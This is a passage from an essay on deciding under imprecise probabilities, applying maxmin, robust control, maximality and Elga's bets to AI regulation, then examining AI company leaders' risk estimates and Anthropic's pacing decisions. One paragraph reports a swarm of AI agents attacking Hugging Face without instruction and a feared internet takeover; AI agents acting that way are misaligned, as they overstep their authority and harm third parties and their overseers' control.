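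Maxmin expected utility can also select an option that is not the best under any probability. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example that we can adapt to AI. Suppose a catastrophe will come either from misuse or from loss of control, and the chance of misuse is between 25% and 75%. One safety project would prevent the whole loss if the cause is misuse and do nothing otherwise. A second would do the reverse, and a third would prevent 40% of the loss in either case. The rule picks the third project, because in the worst case each of the others prevents only 25% of the loss in expectation. But one of the two causes must have a chance of at least 50%, so the project that targets it would prevent at least 50% of the loss in expectation, which is more than the third project's 40%.

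A coin toss between the specialised projects would prevent an average of 50% of the loss, whatever the cause. If half the money buys half the protection, a government could get the same result by splitting its budget evenly between them. If it followed the rule, it would choose that split over the third project and would then be acting as if the two causes were equally likely.

Schervish and colleagues also show that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who follows maxmin expected utility. Unlike minimax regret, the rule ranks options in the same order whatever other options are available. But it violates the sure-thing principle, which minimax regret obeys, as Ellsberg noted.

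People who violate the principle may make plans that they later want to abandon. Suppose you choose bet IV, on black or yellow, over bet III, on red or yellow. Someone then looks at the ball and tells you only whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so maxmin expected utility favours red and you want to switch to III. You would find III at least as good as IV after either announcement, yet you preferred IV beforehand. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* notes that such reversals cannot happen to someone with a single probability distribution. It explains them by treating the decision as a game against a bookie who picks the distribution, and whose best choice depends on what he knows and when he has to choose.

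### Adding weights or a penalty

In maxmin expected utility, a probability at the edge of the set can determine the decision by itself, while one just outside the set has no effect. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual rule in 2005, the *smooth model* of ambiguity. The decision-maker weights each possible probability by how plausible it seems. For each option, she works out the expected loss under each probability, applies a formula that makes large expected losses count disproportionately, and averages the results using the plausibility weights.

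Suppose the minister thinks the probability of danger is either 1% or 10%, with equal weight on each. The expected loss is then 1 or 10 for Permit, and 4.32 or 7.2 for License. A plain average gives 5.5 for Permit and 5.76 for License, so Permit is better. If she squares the expected losses before averaging them, the averages are 50.5 for Permit and 35.3 for License, so License is better.

The model separates her beliefs from her dislike of ambiguity by putting the beliefs in the weights and the dislike in the squaring. But she needs more probabilities than before. With plain averages, she should choose License if the weight on 10% is above 54%. Squaring lowers the threshold to 27%, so a cautious minister needs less evidence of danger. She still has to judge whether the 10% figure has more than a 27% chance of being right.

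Another method, *robust control*, comes from engineering, where it means designing a system to work even if the model of it is somewhat wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it for people who have a single best model of the economy but don't fully trust it. They imagine an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to make a policy look as bad as possible, but faces a penalty that grows as the probabilities move away from the original ones. The more someone trusts the model, the higher they set the penalty.

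We can try this with the median expert's 3% as the best estimate of *p*. The standard penalty is a number θ times the *relative entropy*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| θ | Permit | License | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distrust | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20 | Permit |
| 200 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 20 | Permit |
| 50 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 20 | License |
| 4 | 86.0 | 22.0 | 20 | Ban |

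The same best estimate can lead to any of the three policies, depending on θ. The as-if probability depends on the option, as it does with Ellsberg's weights. When θ is 50, the opponent raises the probability of danger to about 19% for Permit but only to about 5.5% for License, because danger does more damage under Permit.

Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by asking how easily someone could tell the altered model from the original using the available data. If decades of economic statistics would probably expose the difference, the opponent has altered the model too much and the penalty should be higher. This is a sensible test for a central bank. For AI there is no series of past catastrophes to test the models against, so the data would hardly limit the opponent, and the minister would have to decide for herself whether 19% is a reasonable thing to worry about.

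### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for planners who disagree about the future or don't trust forecasts. Planners start with a plan and look for what could make it fail, whereas the usual approach is to predict first and then choose the best plan for the prediction. Applied to License, the method might go like this.

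1. Officials and analysts list the possible policies, the things nobody can predict, and what would count as failure. Suppose they define failure as any loss above 50.
2. A computer model calculates how License turns out under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions about how dangerous AI is, how well licenses work and what other countries do.
3. The analysts search the failures for the few conditions that most of them share. Suppose License usually fails when AI is dangerous and developers move abroad to avoid the rules, and that the loss is then 80.
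4. They change the plan and run it again. An agreement with other countries might cost 3 and reduce the loss in those conditions from 80 to 30.
5. The officials decide whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the change. The agreement saves 50 and costs 3, so it is worthwhile if their probability is above 6%.

The last step is a break-even calculation, so the method still relies on probability, but it delays the question until it is narrower and easier to discuss. RAND worked with a southern California water agency and found that the agency's plan was most vulnerable to a combination of much less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and large cuts in imported water. Managers who can't agree on a climate forecast may still agree on whether that combination justifies some precautions.

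Officials can easily mistake the results of the second step for probabilities. If License fails in 30% of the runs, this doesn't mean it has a 30% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which assumptions to try and how often. A wide range for the danger of AI will produce more failures than a narrow one. Officials who treat the share of failures as a probability are applying the principle of indifference to a list of scenarios, with all the problems of Alexander's 50% rule.

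*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends the method for AI but does not carry out such an analysis. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include too little about what to do when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios, what would trigger each response and what resources they would commit. Companies that disagree about the odds of a disaster could still file compatible plans for responding to one.

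This is a good reason to plan without first agreeing on a number. But an independent panel would have to decide which scenarios go into the registry, and companies would have to decide how much money to set aside for each. Mengesha's case also relies on likelihoods, because he argues that even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure, and that failures become more likely as AI advances.

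### When should a government plan for the worst?

Sunstein, who defended break-even analysis, has also considered when regulators should use minimax loss, which he calls maximin. In *Maximin* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2020), he describes it as generally a terrible idea because it can make regulators give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. But he says eliminating the worst case may make sense in four situations: when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, when it is improbable but so bad that removing it passes an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, when the probabilities have a "fat tail" (extreme outcomes are more likely than one would expect), and when regulators face Knightian uncertainty.

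The rule stands in for probabilities only in the last situation. In the first two, a regulator who minimises expected loss could reach the same decision, and in the third the regulator has to know something about the shape of the distribution. Sunstein adds that the last two become difficult when removing the danger is very expensive or would eliminate very large gains. He also warns that a new technology may offer "miracles", extraordinary benefits of low or unknown probability, which are a mirror image of the worst case. Many people expect both from AI, so a rule based only on the worst case leaves out the possible benefits that also make the decision hard.

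His argument is strongest when the loss from precaution is small. If Ban had a loss of 0.1 in both columns, it would beat Permit at any *p* above 0.1%, so few people would insist on a probability before choosing it. In the original table, Ban has a loss of 20 and beats Permit only when *p* is above 20%. A minister who says that a loss of 20 is worth accepting to avoid a possible loss of 100 would probably not say so if she thought the chance of the larger loss was one in a million.

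## Can someone act and still suspend judgement about the odds?

The minister got a definite answer from maxmin expected utility because that rule uses only the worst end of her range of 1% to 10%. She could instead use *maximality*, which excludes an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. Over her range, the expected loss is 20 for Ban, between 4.32 and 7.2 for License, and between 1 and 10 for Permit. Maximality excludes Ban, since both other options are better at every probability. It leaves License and Permit open, because Permit is better below 5.9% and License is better above it.

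Suppose she now chooses Permit. There is no more exact belief behind her choice, because her belief consists only of the range. This is the most direct denial of the stated-credence claim. The implied-range claim still holds in a weaker form. Permit is open to her only if her range includes probabilities of 5.9% or lower, and Ban would be open only if it reached 50%. An observer can infer from her choice where at least one of her probabilities lies, but little about the others.

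Maximality compares options in pairs, so it can allow a poor one. The philosopher Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares it with a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which requires an option to be best under at least one probability in the set. Suppose the only license available is the badly designed one with losses of 12 and 62, and the minister's range is 10% to 30%. At 30%, this license has an expected loss of 27, compared with 30 for Permit. At 10%, its expected loss is 17, compared with 20 for Ban. Neither rival beats it throughout the range, so maximality allows it. But E-admissibility excludes it, because at every probability in the range at least one of them is better.

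### Is every decision a bet?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that nobody can stop at a range of probabilities. Like Ramsey, he treats every decision as a sort of bet, including a decision to wait for more information. He grants that nobody can produce exact credences, and that even people's rough ones shift with the wording of the question. But when people act, he says, they have to turn their uncertainty into a best guess. His example is a fossil tyrannosaur that he would date to between 66 and 67 million years ago. It would be ridiculous to ask him for the minute of its birth, but if saving the world depended on naming a minute that the animal was equally likely to have been born before or after, he would choose one as carefully as he could.

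Soares adds in *Knightian uncertainty* that caution doesn't need its own decision rule. People who write software to control trains worry about the worst case, and they can do that while minimising expected loss, because a crash would be so harmful.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) accepts that people have to act but denies that this settles what they believe. He defines a degree of belief as the weight someone gives a possibility because of how plausible it seems, and then uses in deciding. He distinguishes this from both the odds at which that person would bet and their as-if probability.

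DiGiovanni's main example is whether pausing AI development would lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. A pause might let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But it might come when AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. Computing power and new methods could build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump afterwards, and careful developers might obey the pause while reckless ones carried on. Someone could think about this for a long time and still be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk or to raise it. If pressed, they might say "lower", but DiGiovanni sees no reason to treat that answer as what they believe.

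Such a person can suspend judgement about which option would have better consequences overall and choose on other grounds. DiGiovanni mentions duties to end present wrongs, such as factory farming, and moral limits on what one may do to people to get a good result. The minister might choose License out of a duty not to expose people to risks they haven't accepted. She uses that duty only to choose between options that the odds do not rule out, unlike an official who would ban AI at any probability above zero.

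This answers Soares better on belief than on behaviour. Suppose she always chooses License when maximality allows it. She would switch to Permit only if License's cost rose by more than 2.8, which would make Permit better throughout her range. Someone who put the danger at exactly 10% would switch at the same point. A colleague with the same range, who thinks the state should restrict people only when it must, would choose between the two like someone who put the danger at 1%. An observer could work out an as-if probability for each of them, but would be wrong to conclude that they disagreed about AI, because their ranges are the same.

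### Why small improvements may not matter

Mark Kaplan's distinction between indifference and indecision also matters when new evidence arrives. DiGiovanni considers the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number rose to 40,000, that would be slightly more evidence for a pause. Someone who had thought a pause exactly as likely to lower the risk as to raise it should then favour a pause, but someone who had suspended judgement need not.

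Suppose this second person's range for "a pause would lower the risk" is 40% to 70%, and the extra signatures are 1.05 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The range then becomes 41.2% to 71%, which still includes 50%. The bottom of the range would reach 50% only if the evidence were at least 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. DiGiovanni defends staying undecided after the extra signatures by pointing out that the same person would have been just as undecided if the letter had had 40,000 signatures from the start.

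We can also measure the minister's indecision. With a range of 1% to 10%, the license must become more than 3.32 cheaper before it beats Permit at every probability in that range.

Research can fail to help for the same reason. It may be possible to study only some of what determines the effect of a pause. If the rest could still decide the answer either way, the research leaves people as undecided as before, so DiGiovanni thinks such research would be futile.

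### Elga's two bets

A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Many philosophers would say that this evidence supports only a range, perhaps 10% to 80%. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) uses this example to argue that a perfectly rational person would always assign a single probability instead of a range.

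He offers such a person two bets on the same claim, one immediately after the other.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She knows in advance that both offers are coming and that her opinion of the claim won't change between them. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If she gave the claim a single probability, she would want A if that probability was below 60% and B if it was above 40%, so she would always take at least one. With a range of 10% to 80%, A looks good at one end and bad at the other, and so does B. She may therefore refuse A and then refuse B, which leaves her $5 worse off than taking both, whether or not the claim is true.

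Elga's argument works against any range of probabilities, given suitable bets. For the minister's range of 1% to 10%, bet A could win 7 if AI is benign and lose 93 if it is dangerous. Bet B could lose 4 if AI is benign and win 96 if it is dangerous. Taking both bets gains 3 in either case. In politics, A might be a subsidy for adopting AI and B a fund for safety measures. The minister could reject the subsidy because AI may be dangerous, then reject the fund because AI may be benign.

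A defender of ranges needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets. The person could bet according to the midpoint of her range, but she would then value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and she has a range because the evidence supports no such exact figure. Or her range could narrow when she acts, so that refusing A would leave her with 60% to 80% and she would then accept B. But under that rule, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, without learning anything about the weather.

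A more popular reply is to judge plans as wholes. Taking both bets beats taking neither whatever happens, so maximality rules out taking neither if she applies it to complete plans. She can still refuse A, as long as she remembers doing so and then accepts B. DiGiovanni relies on the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's version of this reply, in which a later choice need not be judged separately from what came before it.

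Elga objects that the bettor's past makes no difference to what she stands to gain from bet B. B offers the same gains and losses to someone who has the same beliefs, also cares only about money, and never had the chance to take A. If one may refuse B, he argues, so may the other. She might feel bad about breaking a plan, but then she would care about something besides money. Without such a feeling, he thinks, a bare rule against breaking plans makes no more sense than one against breaking mirrors.

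Some defenders accept the loss. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought people had no obligation to make two separate choices fit the same probability. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall had defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at favourable odds, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against these defenders and can only ask readers to picture someone refusing both bets.

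Chandler thinks this is too little to judge a whole theory by. He proposes a weaker test, in which the person also knows that she will choose rationally at the second offer, that her beliefs will stay the same, and that she will remember what she did. Someone who uses maxmin expected utility passes it. She foresees that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, since A alone could have an expected loss of $5. She therefore takes both and gains the $5.

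Maximality fails even Chandler's weaker test. Whatever she does about A, maximality permits her to accept or refuse B, so she can't predict her own choice. If she thinks she is as likely to accept B as to refuse it, then at 80% she expects to gain $5 by refusing A and nothing by accepting it. Refusing A is therefore permissible, and so is refusing B afterwards. But maxmin has a drawback too, because it sometimes requires people to turn down free information, as Jennifer Carr (2019) notes in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*.

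*Why Not Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related argument that people who can't rank some options could do better, even by the preferences they started with, if they committed in advance to a more complete ranking. A commenter replied that this assumes people choose in one short-sighted way, turning down a trade only if the offer ranks below what they already have.

The plan-based reply seems good enough for a government, which keeps records and can consider the subsidy and the safety fund in one budget. But a person who avoids the loss by planning acts as if she had a single probability, like the buyer of de Finetti and Savage's tickets. Taking A alone fits any probability up to 40%, taking both fits 40% to 60%, and taking B alone fits 60% or more. Refusing both is the only choice that fits no probability. Elga's bets therefore support the as-if claim better than they support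 his own conclusion, because she can choose a sensible plan without narrowing what she believes.

### What counts as the status quo?

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Truman Bewley proposed that people who hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one keep to the status quo unless a change is better under every probability in the set. Bewley calls this *inertia* and uses it to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If one official puts the danger from AI between 1% and 10% and another puts it between 5% and 40%, no odds would lead both to bet, because their ranges overlap. Inertia also stops people from paying a little for each of a series of swaps that returns them to where they began, since every swap has to be an improvement under every probability.

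In the three-option example, the starting point can settle the policy.

| Status quo | Range of 1% to 10% | Range of 1% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Keep Permit | Keep Permit |
| License | Keep License | Keep License |
| Ban | Move to Permit or License | Keep Ban |

With the wider range, two governments could agree about the danger and about every loss, yet one would permit AI and the other would ban it, because they define the status quo differently. A government that treats continued development as the status quo would restrict AI only if restriction were better under every probability in the range. A government that treats the present state of the world, without much more powerful AI, as the status quo would permit such AI only if developers showed that it would be an improvement under every probability.

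Bewley identifies the status quo with what a person was already planning to do when a new alternative appeared. This seems to favour continued development, since companies plan to keep building and most governments had no plan to stop them. But we could equally treat powerful AI as the new alternative, and say that most people had planned their lives without it. Jacob Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, and discusses as one reason that existing things of value deserve some loyalty. This reason would support preserving the present world more than continuing the trend of AI development. Cowen would reply that nobody can preserve the present world, because its long period of calm is ending anyway.

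Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with reason, and that someone could just as rationally choose another option that nothing beats. His rule therefore gives neither side an argument for its choice of default.

A government that starts with Permit and keeps it shows an observer only that at least part of its range of probabilities is at or below 5.9%. If it follows Bewley's rule and switches to License, its whole range must be above 5.9%.

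### Are the end points arbitrary?

Giving a range of probabilities means choosing two arbitrary numbers, although ranges are supposed to spare people from choosing even one. Carr asks what evidence could support a range of 20% to 80% over one of 20% to 80.001%. Defenders of ranges can say that the edges are vague, and that probabilities near the middle count for more than those at the edges. Carr replies that these weights are best understood as how confident the person is that their evidence supports each probability. On her view, someone can have a single credence and be unsure whether it is the right one.

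DiGiovanni agrees that exact end points are artificial, but he thinks a rough range is less arbitrary than one number. He also doubts that people can weight the probabilities within the range any more exactly than they could choose a single one. Giving them all equal weight brings back the problem of indifference. Suppose the probability of danger is the chance that someone builds very powerful AI soon, between 10% and 20%, multiplied by the chance that it is dangerous if built, between 20% and 50%. The probability of danger then ranges from 2% to 10%, and the midpoint of 6% favours License. Multiplying the midpoints of the two chances instead gives 5.25%, which favours Permit.

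His reply is convincing against automatic averaging but less so against Carr, who doesn't say that averaging will reveal the correct number. For a minister, the exact endpoints of her range matter only when they fall near a boundary. Moving the top from 10% to 12% changes nothing under maximality, but lowering it from 6% to 5.8% would exclude License.

### Do ranges give too little guidance, or worse results?

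Maximality can permit almost any option. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets may increase population growth, which could affect resources, wild animals, technology and even the risk of extinction. Some plausible ways of weighing those distant effects favour bed nets and others don't, so maximality allows either gift. Critics take this as a reason to reject probability ranges.

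DiGiovanni attributes maximality's lack of guidance to the goal of doing the most good for everyone across the whole future. Maximality gives plenty of guidance about ordinary goals, since no plausible probability makes walking blindly into the road safer than using the pavement. A minister deciding on a pause falls somewhere between these cases. Even if she considers only people alive today, the considerations for and against a pause apply to them too, and her range of probabilities may still straddle 50%.

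Other critics say that ranges lead to worse decisions. DiGiovanni quotes Carl Shulman, who rejects them because coarser credences make both decisions and predictions worse. DiGiovanni replies that this argument is circular. Suppose the minister's best guess under pressure is 7%, and she chooses Permit for reasons of duty. Her choice looks bad at 7%, where Permit has an expected loss of 7 and License one of 6.24, but she declined to adopt that figure. At 3%, which is also in her range, Permit does better, with an expected loss of 3 against 4.96 for License. Testing both methods on practice problems runs into the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how often AI proves dangerous in the problems.

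This reply doesn't work against Elga's bets, because anyone who refuses both gives up $5 whatever the probability. Nor does it work against contests in which people make many predictions and someone checks the results. DiGiovanni accepts that exact forecasts of political events beat chance, but he doubts that this shows how exact we should be about the distant future. No one has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes, so neither he nor Shulman can use one to show which method works better there.

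## Do AI developers and governments act on the probabilities they state?

Some of the people who run AI companies have said that AI has a substantial chance of ending in disaster, and they are still building it. Whether this means they don't believe their own figures depends on what each figure refers to and on what the speaker thinks would happen if his company stopped.

### What the heads of the companies have said

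Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has given a range of 10% to 20% since at least March 2025, but reports differ on what it measures. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he repeated it to The Economist in July 2026 as the chance of a severe outcome. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Musk may not have stated the number himself. According to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026), the interviewer asked whether the risk of killer robots ending civilisation was still 10% to 20%, and Musk did not deny it. In September, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). These are different events, and someone could put the chance of a severe outcome at 20% and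 the chance of extinction far lower.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has stopped giving a number. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Amodei's probability of doom at 10% to 25%. The top of that range matches a remark he made at an Axios event in September 2025, but that remark was about things going very badly, which includes more than extinction. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 how likely AI was to kill everyone, Amodei said he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy. He now prefers to describe the paths that lead to good and bad results. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as saying the risk is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones.

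Sam Altman of OpenAI also declines to state a probability. In July 2026 he called the odds of extinction "very low" but wouldn't give a figure or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). When Fortune asked him in September about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. He added that whether the figure was "10 or eight or six", the industry had to avoid running a risk of that size, and that he believed it could (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"*, 2026). Altman has therefore indicated roughly how much risk he considers too high without stating a credence. He also seems committed to the view that, with enough care, the risk is below 6%.

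Amodei's point about paths is partly right. Suppose the industry has a 70% chance of taking a path with a 2% risk of disaster and a 30% chance of taking one with a 40% risk. The overall risk is then 13.4%. A company deciding what to do needs to know how far it can change the 70%, which the total doesn't show, because each percentage point moved from the bad path to the good one lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. But Amodei hasn't put numbers on the paths either, so his listeners now know less about what he believes than they did when he gave a total.

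### Why a developer can fear AI and still build it

Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 25 units, but the developer can't avoid all of it by closing down, because its rivals would carry on. Its decision should depend on how much the company itself changes the risk.

| Risk if the developer leaves | Risk difference from leaving | Gain needed to justify staying |
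|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 points | 10 units |
| 24.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 units |
| 27% | −2 points | None, and staying is worth a sacrifice of up to 2 units |

The bottom row is for a developer who thinks a less careful company would take its place if it stopped. Such a developer can sincerely believe there is a 25% chance of catastrophe and keep building AI without being inconsistent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he founded Anthropic. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that a company that builds carefully can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Other developers can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they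 turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

The defence depends heavily on whether the developer raises or lowers the risk. Half a unit is a large gain to require, because a unit is a hundredth of a catastrophe. At $13 million per life, the figure in the worked example of US spending, an extra half a percentage point of risk to every American is a loss of about $22 trillion. No company's profits come near that. A developer who admits to raising the risk even slightly has to rely on benefits to the whole of society, such as cures for disease, and has to show that they would not arrive almost as soon without it. So the defence works best for a company that thinks it lowers the risk, but outsiders can hardly check that claim and the company has a strong motive to believe it.

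This defence doesn't cover one of Musk's remarks to The Economist. He said he could see no way to stop AI, which fits the middle row of the table well enough, but added that he sometimes thinks "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it". A stop button would halt everyone, so the risk difference is the whole 10% to 20%. If pressing it removed both the risk and the benefits, not pressing it would make sense only for someone who expected benefits worth at least 10 to 20 units. Musk does expect "incredible abundance for all", and Bostrom's calculations show how a person could sincerely reach such a view. He would then be accepting the risk for the benefits he hopes for, whatever his rivals do.

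### What if every developer reasons this way?

In a hypothetical industry with five developers, each puts the risk at 25%. Each gains 1 unit by staying and thinks that leaving would lower the risk by only 0.5 points, since the other four would take over its customers and researchers. All five therefore stay. Together they gain 5 units but face a 25% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 25. The five separate risk reductions add up to only 2.5 points because each developer assumes that the other four keep going.

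This is the trap in the race models. A developer who uses the marginal-effect defence ("I would stop, but the others wouldn't") ought therefore to want a rule that stops or slows all of them. If a joint slowdown would cut the risk from 25% to 15% and halve the gain of each of the five developers, together they would give up 2.5 units to save an expected 10. The best evidence of what such a developer believes is which limits it would accept if its rivals had to accept them too.

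Amodei does fairly well on this test, up to a point. He has asked for a law that would let the government block the training of dangerous models, and for a "speed limit" on using new models to build their successors. Yet he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers it infeasible because of what he expects other people to do. He thinks a pause would be undesirable even if it happened, because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it can be built safely.

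In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, a question Scott Alexander has put to him. Amodei's answer would be more informative than anything Anthropic has done so far, because nobody could explain it by pointing to rivals. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still say no.

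The other objection is that a developer's rivals react to what it does. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race. He had earlier complained, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of an essay Amodei published in January 2026, that Amodei assumes others will go ahead regardless. If Anthropic's progress makes OpenAI and Google move faster, the developer in the table that expected 24.5% after its departure has underestimated how much leaving would help.

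The table also leaves out the option of following. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can pull others towards better practices without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Suppose the risk is 25% with Anthropic in front, 25.5% without Anthropic, and 24% with Anthropic a year behind. Leading is then better than leaving, as he argues, but following is better than both unless the lead is worth more than 1 unit. Comparing only "Anthropic leads" with "Anthropic doesn't exist" omits this option, just as comparing only Ban with Permit omits License.

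Recent evidence on whether rivals respond is mixed. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully honoured it, because real access would expose their trade secrets. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and hostile report. Those releases make it harder to believe that either Anthropic's example or its departure would slow everyone down.

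### What can we infer from Anthropic's decisions?

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy applies the marginal-effect defence. If a rival is a few weeks behind, a pause by Anthropic might lower the risk by 0.1 points, and a company that valued those weeks at more than 0.1 units would refuse to pause at almost any overall level of risk. So the decision puts no useful upper limit on Anthropic's credence, and a company that simply wanted the revenue would have made the same decision.

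Seven months later Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of his two essays on the subject, gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had started to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

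Amodei's probability of disaster may have risen, but his essay also contains an explanation for his change of view that doesn't require it. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he now thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". Suppose a year's delay does 2 units of harm, a disaster does 100, and the risk of disaster is 25% in both 2023 and 2026. The delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 8% of that risk. Someone who thought that a pause would remove 1% of the risk in 2023 and 20% in 2026 should have opposed the first pause and supported the second, even though their probability of disaster stayed the same.

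In November Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) from that month to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company reassigned more than 100 people from developing capabilities to safety and alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

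Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

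Suppose a year of extra time would cut the risk from 25% to 15%, and that shorter delays help in proportion. The six weeks in Amodei's description would then lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, and the three days in Lifland's model by about 0.08. Each figure limits how much someone who holds that view could sensibly give up for the delay. We don't know what Anthropic gave up, so we can't tell which view it was acting on. The calculation also counts only the time gained. Amodei's stated purpose was to protect the new model from theft and align it better, which could justify the delay even if it didn't slow the rest of the world at all.

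Critics who think the risk is high regard all this as far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models lay ahead, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China proved determined to race whatever happened, he would accept the logic of the marginal effect and have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

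There are other explanations for what Anthropic did. It went public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that Anthropic released two new frontier models that same month and that Democrats were about to take control of Congress, which gives any AI company a reason to help shape the coming law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would protect the incumbents. Some readers had dismissed the September essay as marketing for the share sale. Alberto mentions that reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but chooses to take Amodei at his word. We can't tell from these decisions who is right, because each motive would have led to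 roughly the same ones.

### OpenAI's pauses and its employees' choices

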